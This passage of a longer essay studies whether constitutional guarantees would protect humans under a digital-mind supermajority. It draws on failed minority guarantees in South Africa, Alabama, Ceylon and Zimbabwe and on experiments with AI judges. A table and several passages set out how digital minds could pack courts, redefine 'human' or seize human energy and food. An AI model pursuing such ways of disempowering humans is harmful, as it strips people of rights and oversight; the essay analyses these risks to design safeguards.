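Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect this loss of power to what Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people live in the same territory at the same time, and resources are moderately scarce. Their abilities are similar enough that nobody can dominate everyone else, and everyone is vulnerable to attack and can have their plans blocked by others acting together. Fair rules then serve everyone's interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in the city, and leave open whether artificial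 persons, who could be in several places at once, would be roughly equal to humans.

In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to ever resist humans or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. Humans could be in the same position under a digital supermajority.

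Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves hold that persons can make valid claims on society because of their capacities, not because others profit from honoring those claims. On this view, a loss of equality would remove a selfish reason for treating humans justly but not the moral one. The moral reason would protect humans only if enough digital officials and soldiers believed it, and kept believing it when they could breach the guarantee without consequences to themselves.

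## What happened when majorities turned against entrenched guarantees

South Africa, the American South, Ceylon and Zimbabwe are rough precedents. In each place, a constitution entrenched a promise to a minority that the people in power later wanted to remove. All four promises failed, mostly through methods that courts accepted as legal.

### South Africa: a larger Senate

Britain united four colonies as South Africa in 1910. In one of them, the Cape, men of any race could vote if they passed property and literacy tests, and section 35 of the new constitution protected this arrangement. According to the text in Hansard (1909), the record of debates in the British Parliament, no law could disqualify a Cape voter "by reason of his race or colour only" unless two thirds of all the members of both houses, sitting together, voted for it. Section 152 doubly entrenched the guarantee by requiring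 the same majority for any change to section 35 or to section 152 itself.

British politicians disagreed about how much protection the two-thirds rule gave. Sir Gilbert Parker thought history showed that a franchise, once given, is never taken away. Ramsay MacDonald, a future prime minister, called the rule "no safeguard at all". He calculated that if the other three provinces voted together, they would need only nine of the Cape's representatives to reach two-thirds. In theory, Britain could also block a law taking away the franchise. *Responsible government in the Dominions* records that Lord Crewe, introducing the bill in the House of Lords, indicated that such a law might be refused royal assent.

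MacDonald turned out to be right about African voters. Parliament moved them to a separate roll in 1936 with the required two-thirds majority, and by then Britain had given up control over South African laws. Parliament had already diluted the votes of everyone who wasn't white. In 1930 it gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it dropped the property and literacy tests for white men only. Neither law disqualified anybody, so ordinary majorities were enough.

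This left the voters whom the state called Coloured, most of them people of mixed ancestry. The South African Institute of Race Relations' *A Survey of Race Relations* put the whole Coloured population at about 1.24 million in 1955, just under 9% of the country. In 1956, Ausi wrote in *The Story of the Coloured Vote, and the Myth of "Cape Liberalism"* that their vote had dwindled to "little more than a token". But they could still swing some Cape seats against the National Party, which had won power in 1948 on a program of apartheid.

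The party lacked a two-thirds majority, so it tried several ways around the rule:

1. In June 1951 Parliament moved Coloured voters to a separate roll by simple majorities in each house. The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously declared the law invalid in March 1952. Prime Minister D. F. Malan rejected the ruling the same day, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*.
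2. Parliament then declared itself a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges, and in August 1952 it did so. The Appellate Division unanimously held in November that this court was only Parliament under another name.
3. Malan's government accepted defeat and won the 1953 election with Coloured voters still on the common roll. It then looked for opposition members who would supply the missing votes. The newspaper report *Cape Voting Bill* describes how its bill failed at a joint session that September.
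4. In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89.

The Senate Act also doubled the number of nominated senators to sixteen and let the majority party in each province choose all of that province's senators, whom the parties had previously shared in proportion. Without these changes, the extra seats would not have been enough. The National Party ended up with 77 of the 89 Senate seats, which together with its 94 members in the lower house gave it 171 votes, five more than it needed for two thirds. The constitution let an ordinary law set the Senate's composition, so Strijdom needed only simple majorities to get his two thirds. *Senate Bill Passed* (The Press, 1955) reported that the old Senate approved the bill by 24 votes to 15.

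When the two houses met in February 1956, the Labour leader called the sitting "a packed Parliament and a fraud" and walked out with his party, according to The Press's *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956). The joint sitting revived the 1951 law and repealed the entrenchment.

Two Coloured voters challenged this in *Collins v. Minister of the Interior* and lost by ten votes to one in November 1956. Horrell summarizes the reasoning in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa*. The Chief Justice considered each act separately and found both lawful, because the Senate Act didn't affect anyone's vote and the later act, which did, had the required two-thirds majority. Justice Schreiner, dissenting, considered the scheme as a whole and held that a Senate created solely to supply a two-thirds majority was not a "House of Parliament" in the sense that section 152 intended. The government had raised the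 number of judges for constitutional cases to eleven, which let it appoint new ones, but with only one dissent, their votes weren't decisive.

Many people objected. Women of the Black Sash movement kept vigil outside Parliament, and thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria, all National Party supporters, signed a petition, according to South African History Online. None of them could impose a consequence the government cared about, since its voters had just returned it with more seats. Coloured voters elected four members separately from 1958, until Parliament abolished those seats with effect from 1970.

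Section 137 of the same constitution, which made English and Dutch (later Afrikaans) equal official languages, had the same protection as section 35; Hansard shows the two sections side by side in the entrenching clause. The packed Parliament could have repealed section 137 as easily, but didn't. The threshold was the same for both sections, so it cannot explain why only section 137 survived. English speakers were a large share of the white electorate and owned much of the country's industry.

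### The American South: a right that nobody repealed

The Fifteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, adopted in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone the vote "on account of race, color or previous condition of servitude". It is still in force, but for about sixty years it did very little to protect most black Southerners' right to vote.

Black voting in the South declined gradually. Pildes points out in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000) that two thirds of black men voted in the presidential election of 1880, three years after federal troops withdrew from the South. White Democrats then regained control through violence, ballot fraud and gerrymandering, and between 1890 and 1908 every former Confederate state adopted new constitutional limits on voting. The president of Alabama's convention said openly that its purpose was to establish white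 supremacy within the limits of the federal Constitution.

Alabama's 1901 constitution did not mention black voters. Until the end of 1902, veterans and their descendants could register for life, as could anyone who understood the duties of citizenship and had "good character" in the judgment of local registrars. From 1903, new applicants had to meet much harder tests of literacy, employment or property.

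Jackson Giles, a janitor at the federal courthouse in Montgomery, had voted in the city since 1871. When registrars refused to register him in 1902, he sued on behalf of himself and more than five thousand others. Booker T. Washington, the best-known black leader of the time, secretly arranged and paid for the case while publicly counseling patience.

In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Justice Holmes of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted Giles's allegations for the sake of argument but gave two reasons for denying relief. First, if Alabama's registration scheme was a fraud on the Constitution, as Giles said, the Court could not take part by adding his name to a fraudulent list. Second, if most white people in Alabama were determined to keep black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". An effective remedy would require the Court to supervise the state's elections with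 its own officers, which it was not prepared to do. Holmes concluded that relief from a political wrong had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington.

Three justices dissented, including David Brewer, who thought the case was ordinary because an official had wrongly denied a citizen's right and courts had heard such claims before. Foner observes in *The Court* that Holmes sent Giles back to the "people" of Alabama even though the dispute was about who those people were. Humans who appealed to a digital court could get the same answer.

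Holmes's first reason is bad logic, but the second is harder to dismiss. The Court had no officers to send, and it had good reason to doubt that the president or Congress would send any. Giles sued again, this time for damages. Alabama's supreme court held that if the scheme was void, the registrars had no power to register him, and if it was valid, they were immune. The U.S. Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 1904. The House had overturned more than thirty Southern elections between 1869 and 1900 because of fraud or violence against black voters. But a month after the second Giles case, it declined to rule on South Carolina's new constitution and left the matter to the courts, so each branch could now say that the job belonged to the other.

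Louisiana's official rolls listed 130,334 registered black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 730 in 1910, a fall of more than 99% in fourteen years. The early figures are probably inflated, since officials padded the rolls to disguise ballot stuffing. At the start of 1897, the rolls listed 103% of the state's adult white men. But the collapse was real, and an ordinary registration law caused most of it before Louisiana adopted its new constitution. According to estimates cited by Pildes, black registration fell from 95.6% to 9.5% in the year to January 1898.

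Six years after *Giles*, the British politician Parker gave the United States as an example to support his belief that nobody ever takes back a franchise.

The amendment's text had not changed since 1870, but by 1965 a national majority was willing to enforce it. The Voting Rights Act of that year let the federal government send its own examiners to register voters, much like the remedy Holmes had said a court couldn't provide. In Alabama, 19% of black adults were registered just before the act and 52% by 1967.

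### Ceylon: new citizens, a new language and a new constitution

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became independent in 1948 with a Sinhalese majority and several minorities. Section 29(2) of its constitution barred Parliament from making "persons of any community or religion liable to disabilities or restrictions" that others did not face, or giving any community a privilege that others lacked. A law that broke this rule was void. Amending the constitution required the votes of two thirds of all members of the lower house.

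Parliament got around section 29(2) within two years. More than 700,000 Tamils of Indian origin lived in Ceylon, mostly tea estate workers and their families, and they had voted in 1947. The Citizenship Act of 1948 required people born on the island to show that their father had been born there too, or else both their paternal grandfather and great-grandfather. Few estate workers had the papers to prove this, and many didn't meet the test. A separate act let some apply for citizenship, but the conditions were strict and the process was slow. In 1949 Parliament restricted the vote to citizens. The Indian Tamils' party, which had won several seats in 1947, won none in 1952.

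Kodakan Pillai, a compatriot of these workers, took the case to the Privy Council in London, which was still Ceylon's highest court, and lost in 1953. The judges accepted that a legislature may not do indirectly what it is forbidden to do directly. But they held that every state has to decide who its citizens are, and that testing for family connection to the country was a normal way to do it. In their view, the act did not impose a disability on any community because it named none.

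The Official Language Act of 1956 made Sinhala the only official language. A Tamil clerk named Kodeeswaran lost a pay rise because he hadn't passed a Sinhala test, and in 1964 a district judge agreed with him that the language law was void. The Supreme Court reversed this without ruling on section 29(2), holding that a civil servant could not sue the government for his salary. In 1969 the Privy Council said that he could and sent the case back for a ruling on the language law, but the courts never gave one.

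In a 1964 case on another matter, the Privy Council called section 29(2) part of a "solemn balance of rights" among Ceylon's citizens and suggested that nobody could amend it. A left-wing coalition won well over two thirds of the seats in 1970 and chose to replace the constitution instead of amending it. Members of parliament met in a different hall as a Constituent Assembly and claimed authority directly from the people. The main Tamil party walked out in 1971, and the assembly adopted a new constitution without section 29(2) in 1972. It confirmed Sinhala as the official language, gave Buddhism "the foremost place", and took away the courts' power to strike down laws once Parliament had passed them. The government had also ended appeals to the Privy Council.

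The estate workers eventually got something back. India and Ceylon agreed in 1964 that 525,000 of them would go to India and 300,000 would become citizens of Ceylon. Tea was the country's chief export, and in the 1980s the workers' main union used strikes and the votes of members who were already citizens to win citizenship for many more. In 2003 Parliament granted citizenship to most of those who still lacked it.

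### Zimbabwe: guarantees with an end date

Zimbabwe's white minority, about 3% of the population, owned most of the country's best farmland when its rule ended in 1980. The constitution that the parties negotiated at Lancaster House in London protected it in two main ways:

- Voters on a separate "white roll", which also included Asian and mixed-race voters, elected 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly. For seven years only a unanimous vote of the House could change this. After that, 70 votes were enough.
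- The state could compulsorily buy farmland for resettlement only if it was under-used, and had to pay prompt and adequate compensation, which the owner could take abroad. For ten years only a unanimous vote could change this too.

The 20 white-roll members could always prevent a unanimous vote, so these rules worked much like a human consent rule, and they held until they expired. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, the first year it could do so without unanimity. In 1990, when the other protection expired, it amended the property clause to cover any land, replaced "adequate" compensation with "fair", and stopped courts from questioning the amount.

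For most of the next decade, the government took fairly little land. Foreign donors disliked the idea, and the farms earned export revenue and employed hundreds of thousands of people. This changed in 2000, when voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. The ruling party feared losing the coming election, partly because white farmers and their workers supported the opposition. The ruling party's supporters began occupying farms, and Parliament amended the constitution to make Britain responsible for paying for the land.

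The Supreme Court ruled against the government's program later that year. Ruling-party militants invaded the court building, and ministers told the judges they could not guarantee their safety. Chief Justice Anthony Gubbay agreed to retire early. The government replaced him and enlarged the court from five judges to eight, and in December 2001 the new bench approved the program. A 2005 amendment transferred the listed farms to the state and barred owners from challenging the transfer in court.

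The farmers then turned to an outside guarantor, the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. The tribunal ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had discriminated against them by race and owed them compensation. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and in 2010 the bloc's leaders suspended the tribunal instead of penalizing Zimbabwe. Only a few hundred of roughly 4,500 white commercial farmers stayed on their land. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, and it made the first small payments in 2025.

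Breaking the guarantee to landowners in Zimbabwe was also extremely expensive for the majority. The economy shrank by about 40% between 2000 and 2008, though bad monetary policy caused much of the decline. Landowners who expected protection because the state needed their exports were right about the state's interests, but they didn't foresee that a ruling party at risk of losing power would sacrifice those interests.

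### A property clause that has survived so far

South Africa's present constitution also protects property. Section 25 allows the state to expropriate it only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and with "just and equitable" compensation. The majority has a strong incentive to weaken this protection, because white South Africans are about 7% of the population and, according to a 2017 government audit, owned 72% of the farmland owned by individuals.

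In December 2021 the governing African National Congress (ANC) tried to amend section 25 of South Africa's constitution to allow expropriation of land without compensation. It needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly and got 204, with 145 against. The Democratic Alliance voted no to defend private property. The Economic Freedom Fighters voted no because they wanted the amendment to go further and put all land in state custody. They and the ANC together held 274 seats, enough to pass an amendment if they had agreed on the wording.

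As with Germany's debt rules, the amendment's opponents had no common program. Section 25 also protects every homeowner and bank in the country, not just white farmers, so it has far more defenders than a clause protecting only whites would have.

The ANC continued its effort with an Expropriation Act, which Parliament passed by ordinary majority and President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. The act allows "nil" compensation where that would be just and equitable, for instance when an owner has abandoned the land or is holding it only until its price rises. The Democratic Alliance, which had joined a coalition government after the ANC lost its majority in 2024, challenged the act in court, and the U.S. president cut aid to South Africa. A formal amendment has become harder because the ANC, the Economic Freedom Fighters and former president Jacob Zuma's new party together won 256 seats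 in 2024, eleven short of two thirds. The protection offered by the property clause may therefore now depend more on how judges interpret "just and equitable" than on the clause's wording.

### What studies of many countries find

Five cases, in which four guarantees failed and one survived, don't show how constitutional promises usually fare. David Law and Mila Versteeg's *Sham Constitutions* (2013) uses about three decades of data to compare the rights that constitutions promised with how governments behaved. It distinguishes constitutions that promise a lot and deliver it, "sham" constitutions that promise a lot and deliver little, and constitutions that promise little. In its data, shams are common, particularly in authoritarian states. A long list of rights for biological humans would therefore be weak evidence that they were safe.

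In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether adding a right to a constitution changes how governments behave. They combined statistics on constitutions from nearly every country since the Second World War with case studies and survey experiments. For rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech or freedom from torture, they found no reliable sign that governments behaved better after adopting them. They found more evidence of improvement for rights that people exercise through organizations, especially the rights to form trade unions and political parties.

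Their explanation is that a union or party has members, money, lawyers and a strong interest in its own survival, so it can notice a violation, tell its members and organize a response. Individuals with a right to free speech may number in the millions, but each has to hope that somebody else will act. Even organizations usually only delay a determined government rather than stop it.

The statistics cannot rule out that countries with strong unions are more likely to put union rights in their constitutions. If organizations do help protect rights, humans should hold as many of their rights as possible through bodies such as churches, parties, farming cooperatives and hospital associations. A human organization could watch for violations and sue over them, but its members would have little labor and few votes to withhold, so its threats would be weaker than those of the unions and parties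 in Chilton and Versteeg's data.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) compares how often countries amend their constitutions with how difficult the formal rules make it. The rules predicted surprisingly little. A better predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution, which Ginsburg and Melton take as a sign of its "amendment culture", or how willing it is to revise its constitution. The study counts amendments of every kind, so it does not show that high amendment thresholds fail to protect minorities in particular. But it does suggest that humans should care whether a new society of digital minds, which would have no amendment habits of its own, learns to regard amendment as a last resort.

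### Six methods of defeat

The majorities in these cases used six main methods, all of which would be available to digital minds.

| Method | Where a majority used it | How digital minds could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | South Africa's Senate; Zimbabwe's Supreme Court | Add copies of loyal legislators or judges |
| Reinterpretation | *Collins*; the Privy Council on Ceylon's citizenship law | Read "life" as a right not to be deleted |
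| Administrative evasion | Alabama's registrars | Lose or delay humans' applications for food or energy |
| Redefinition | Ceylon's Citizenship Act | Exclude people with brain implants from "human" |
| Replacement | Ceylon in 1972 | Found a new state, or adopt a constitution in the name of a mostly digital people |
| Expiry | Zimbabwe in 1987 and 1990 | Wait |

Redefinition can also happen one person at a time. In the 1950s, South African officials sorted the whole population by race. Horrell reports allegations that some of them pushed pencils through people's hair to decide who was Coloured and who was African. By May 1956 they had ruled on 18,469 disputed cases, classing 1,182 people as white, 9,642 as Coloured and 7,645 as African. The minister said officials had already come across 90,000 borderline cases. A person reclassified as African could lose a job, a home or a place at school,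 and had thirty days to appeal. Officials sometimes assigned members of the same family to different races.

The human consent rule seems well worth having, but it guards against only some of the ways in which majorities have won. A similar rule would probably have saved the Coloured vote in 1956, because a packed Senate could not have consented on Coloured voters' behalf. In Zimbabwe, a permanent version might have blocked the amendments of 1987 and 1990, though hardly the farm occupations. It would not have helped Jackson Giles, since Alabama never amended the federal Constitution, or the estate workers, who lost their votes through ordinary laws. The Constituent Assembly of 1972 would have ignored it along with the rest of the old constitution.

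### How far the lessons carry over

These four cases are good evidence of how guarantees fail but poor evidence of how often, because they are a biased sample. Historians write about guarantees that collapsed in a dramatic court case, not about amendments nobody proposed because they were sure to fail. South Africa's language clause is easy to overlook for this reason. A fair sample would include the autonomy of the Åland Islands, which has lasted a century, as well as the failures in Cyprus and Hong Kong and the broken treaties with Native Americans.

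The minorities also had resources that humans might lack. Ceylon's tea estates depended on Tamil workers. Millions of black Southerners moved north, where their votes gave politicians in Washington a reason to care about Alabama. Those who stayed could boycott buses and shops that needed their business. Even so, black Southerners waited more than sixty years after *Giles* for effective protection of their right to vote. White Zimbabweans could emigrate, and most did. If digital minds governed every country, humans could not move to one where their votes counted for more.

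The comparison is partly reassuring for humans. The National Party targeted Coloured voters because those voters decided elections in particular seats, and Zimbabwe's rulers turned on white farmers when the farmers backed a serious opposition. Humans with 1% of the vote would rarely decide anything, so digital parties would have less reason to take their votes away. Digital minds also might not feel anything like the racial hatred that drove events in Alabama. Human land and energy would still be in danger, because a majority could want them even without such hatred.

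The speed of digital officials would probably make matters worse. The South African courts delayed the government for more than five years, which gave the opposition time to organize and fight an election. Much of that delay came from the ordinary pace of hearings, campaigns and parliamentary sessions. Digital officials working a thousand times faster could get from the first invalid law to the final judgment in about two days.

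The Fifteenth Amendment is the most hopeful of these examples because the guarantee, long ignored, took effect again once someone was willing to enforce it. That is a good reason to keep human rights in the text even when nobody is honoring them. Late enforcement works better for votes than for food, however. Alabama could register people in 1965 whom it had turned away for decades, but humans who lost their food or energy supply would die before a later majority could restore it.

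## Judicial review by digital judges

Restoring a lost food or energy supply in time would take a court that could act within days. Under a digital supermajority, most or all of its judges would be digital. Any court needs four things to protect a minority:

- jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case, which federal courts lacked when Julia Martinez sued her tribe
- independence from the government, which Zimbabwe's Supreme Court lost when ministers would no longer guarantee the judges' safety
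- a reading of the text that favors the claim, which Ceylon's estate workers failed to get from the Privy Council
- officials who obey, which Justice Holmes doubted he would find in Alabama.

Jurisdiction may be the easiest part of a court's power to take away. In 1868, while the U.S. Supreme Court was considering a newspaper editor's challenge to his detention by the army, Congress repealed the law that let it hear his appeal, and the Court dismissed the case. A court's independence also depends on details that ordinary laws often govern. In December 2024 Germany wrote its Constitutional Court's sixteen seats and twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, so that a bare majority could no longer change them. Humans would want their constitution to include the same details and to require human consent for changing them.

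### Courts and people who cannot win elections

The best-known argument for courts as protectors of minorities began in footnote 4 of *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable oil across state lines, and said that judges should normally defer to legislatures on economic questions. But in the footnote, it suggested that courts might need to look harder at a law if prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" had disabled the political processes that usually protect them.

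John Hart Ely, a law professor, built a theory on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should leave most value choices to voters but make sure the political process is fair. A group that loses a vote on milk can usually trade its support on another issue for help with milk next year. He thought courts should step in when those in power block that kind of change, or when hostility keeps a majority from recognizing interests it shares with a minority.

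Humans with 1% of the vote might have nothing to offer other groups in exchange for support, even if nobody disliked them. But Ely's theory doesn't protect every group that keeps losing. Legislatures consistently vote against burglars' interests, for example, and have good reason to. Humans would have to show that digital legislators had ignored or misjudged their interests, rather than weighed them and decided that other interests mattered more.

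Ely also argued that courts have little reason to distrust a majority that puts itself at a disadvantage. If digital legislators gave humans a food allowance, it should therefore survive a digital taxpayer's discrimination claim. If humans had instead written the allowance into the constitution while they still held most of the votes, the taxpayer could argue that the human majority had favored itself.

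In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the 78 cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down federal laws. He found that the Court's dominant views never differed for long from those of the lawmaking majority. The main reason was turnover. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in each term.

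Dahl left out state laws, so he did not count cases like *Barnette*, in which the Court protected a minority from a state. Justices also serve much longer now. But his explanation, that new appointments keep the Court in line with the national majority, seems sound, and at first the delay between appointments might help humans. A digital electorate that doubled every month could reach two thirds of the vote before a vacancy would typically arise. Judges from the human era would then be reviewing the laws of a digital legislature. A digital majority that did not want to wait could still add seats to the court, as South Africa's government did.

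The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to judicial review on democratic grounds. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what rights require. A court settles the disagreement by majority vote, just as a legislature does, but only a handful of unelected judges vote. Billions of digital citizens could fairly raise this objection if nine judges kept striking down their energy law.

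Waldron limits his argument against judicial review to societies whose democratic institutions work well and whose citizens mostly care about rights. He also distinguishes the majority that makes a decision from the majority whose interests are at stake, and thinks tyranny is a real danger when they coincide. On energy prices, the two majorities would coincide almost exactly, because digital minds would both set the price and benefit from it. His objection is therefore weakest in the cases where humans would most need a court, but the judges of a digital court would come from the same majority.

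### Whether a digital judge must be partial

Judges often rule for people unlike themselves. In the 1970s, an all-male U.S. Supreme Court struck down laws that discriminated against women. A digital judge could also rule for humans, but humans would have reason to worry about three sources of bias.

A judge has a *bias of interest* when the judge stands to gain or lose from the ruling. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a bootlegger's conviction because the mayor who tried him earned $12 for convicting him and would have earned nothing for acquitting him. A digital judge would have a stake in any case about energy. That stake would be largest just after digital minds reached two thirds of the vote, as would the majority's temptation to take human resources. In the 120-to-1 example, taking all the humans' energy at that point would give each digital mind, including the judges,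 about sixty times as much energy as before.

Disqualifying every digital judge would not remove the conflict of interest, since human judges would have an even larger stake on the other side. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court applied the rule of necessity and ruled on federal judges' own pay, because every judge who could have heard the case had the same interest in it. A digital court would presumably hear cases about human protections on the same grounds.

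*Bias of understanding* comes from not knowing what a litigant's life is like. In 2009 the Supreme Court considered a school's strip search of a thirteen-year-old girl suspected of hiding ibuprofen. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the Court, told a reporter that her colleagues had never been a thirteen-year-old girl. The Court later held the search unconstitutional, eight to one. Nobody knows whether her view changed any votes, but the case shows why a minority might want even one seat on a court.

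Today's AI models seem to learn a lot about human life from human writing. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that judges often use. The models' average answers were usually close to the human ones, although people disagreed with each other far more than the models did. Digital minds that learned mostly from other digital minds might match human judgments less closely.

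A third risk is *bias built in by the maker*. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that somebody has to decide whether an AI system reads laws by their wording or by their purpose. This choice might determine whether a human right to "life" includes food. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that companies currently write most of the policies that shape AI behavior, often with little public input. A maker could test thousands of versions of a digital judge and install the one that ruled as it wanted, whereas a president who appoints a judge has to guess how that judge will rule.

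Bias of interest and bias of understanding would vary from case to case and judge to judge. A maker's bias could affect every judge of the same design, and is probably the most dangerous of the three.

### Experiments on AI judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked.

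In a later experiment, courts had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner was not entirely reassured and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

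Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, comparing three AI models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in all. People balanced the legal rule against fairness in the particular case. The models mostly ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the litigant made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Whoever writes a digital judge's instructions could therefore decide many cases in advance.

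Other results only partly fit the picture of a judge without feelings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for biases found in people. The models had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as virtuous, but were slightly less prone to let one good quality influence their view of a person's other qualities. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because the average is correct only if the judges share no bias.

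Rule-bound judges would help humans whose rights were specific. They would not be swayed by how sympathetic a litigant was, so even an unpopular human with a right to 120 units of energy a month would probably get them. They would also follow favorable precedents from the human era. But humans would do badly wherever a neutral rule harmed them. Rule-bound judges would see a uniform energy price as equal treatment, and would probably have upheld South Africa's packed Senate too. If digital judges turned out to be like these models, drafters should promise humans quantities and deadlines rather than "dignity".

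These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and the models had no stake in the outcomes. None of the experiments set a human litigant against a digital one, so they provide no direct evidence of bias against humans as a group.

### One judge copied nine times

Courts put several judges on important cases partly because a group makes fewer mistakes. The mathematical basis is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out. If an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, then a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more so as the group grows.

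Suppose that nine judges each err with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 9

which is about 2%. If the nine are identical copies that have read the same papers, they all err together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Eight extra judges have added nothing. An appeal wouldn't help either if another copy heard it.

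Copies of a digital judge could differ a little, because AI systems often include some randomness and the copies' experiences might diverge. Their random errors would then partly cancel out, but a misreading that came from the original's training would remain.

An average error rate can also hide who suffers from the errors. If one case in five concerns human rights, a judge who decides all of those cases wrongly and every other case correctly also has an error rate of 20%. A court with nine copies of this judge would rule against humans in every human rights case, and other litigants would think the court was excellent.

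Using judges of different designs would help only to the extent that their errors differed. If three independent designs had three seats each, two of the designs would have to err for the majority to be wrong, which would happen about 10% of the time. A design with five of the nine seats would decide every case alone. A constitution could bar any design, or family of related designs, from holding a majority.

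Current models suggest that this would help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and counted disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using the formula

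*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *c* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the same kinds of task. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

Using judges from different makers barely reduced the correlation between them, since models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. Better models may make the problem worse, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

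The same pattern appears in legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

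Dissents could therefore be valuable. The constitution might let a single judge block a law that limited human rights. But if nine independent judges each erred 20% of the time, at least one would wrongly object to a valid law about 87% of the time. The digital majority would not tolerate that for long. A weaker rule would let one dissent trigger a rehearing before judges of a different design.

### Courts with human members

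Human judges could improve a court of digital judges because they would probably make different mistakes from their digital colleagues. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, less accurate members can make a panel worse, so this argument would weaken if human judges fell far behind in ability. Humans might still want human judges for their understanding of human life.

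For centuries, a foreigner on trial in England could ask for a jury *de medietate linguae* ("of half tongue"), with six English and six foreign members. Parliament made this generally available in the 1350s, partly to reassure foreign merchants, and abolished it in 1870. Because juries had to be unanimous, the six foreigners could prevent a conviction. On a court that decides by majority vote, equal numbers of human and digital judges could produce ties, so the rule for ties would matter as much as the number of seats. Human challengers would lose if a tie left the law in force, but if a tie suspended the law, human judges voting together would have a veto. England also had a reason to accommodate foreign merchants because it wanted their trade, and biological humans might have less to offer a digital majority.

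Foreign judges can hold the deciding votes on Bosnia's Constitutional Court. The president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses three of the Bosnian court's nine judges, and these three cannot be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbors. In 2000 the court held by five votes to four that Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs were constituent peoples throughout the country, so neither of its two halves could treat any of them as outsiders. The three foreign judges and two Bosniak judges outvoted the Serb and Croat judges. The Serb half, Republika Srpska, never fully accepted the court, and its assembly voted in 2023 to stop applying the court's decisions. The international official who oversees the peace agreement annulled that vote. Without him, the foreign judges would have had no way to deal with officials who refused to obey.

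Foreign judges have much less power in Hong Kong. The Court of Final Appeal normally sits with five judges, at most one of them from overseas, and the standing committee of China's legislature can override its interpretation of Hong Kong's Basic Law. The foreign judges' main influence has been the respectability they lend the court, which they can withdraw by resigning. Two serving British judges resigned in 2022 after China imposed a national security law. Jonathan Sumption, a retired British judge, left in 2024 and wrote that the rule of law in Hong Kong was profoundly compromised. The resignations embarrassed the government, but the law stayed in force. A human judge could also resign from a digital court, but this would matter only if digital citizens cared what humans thought of their courts.

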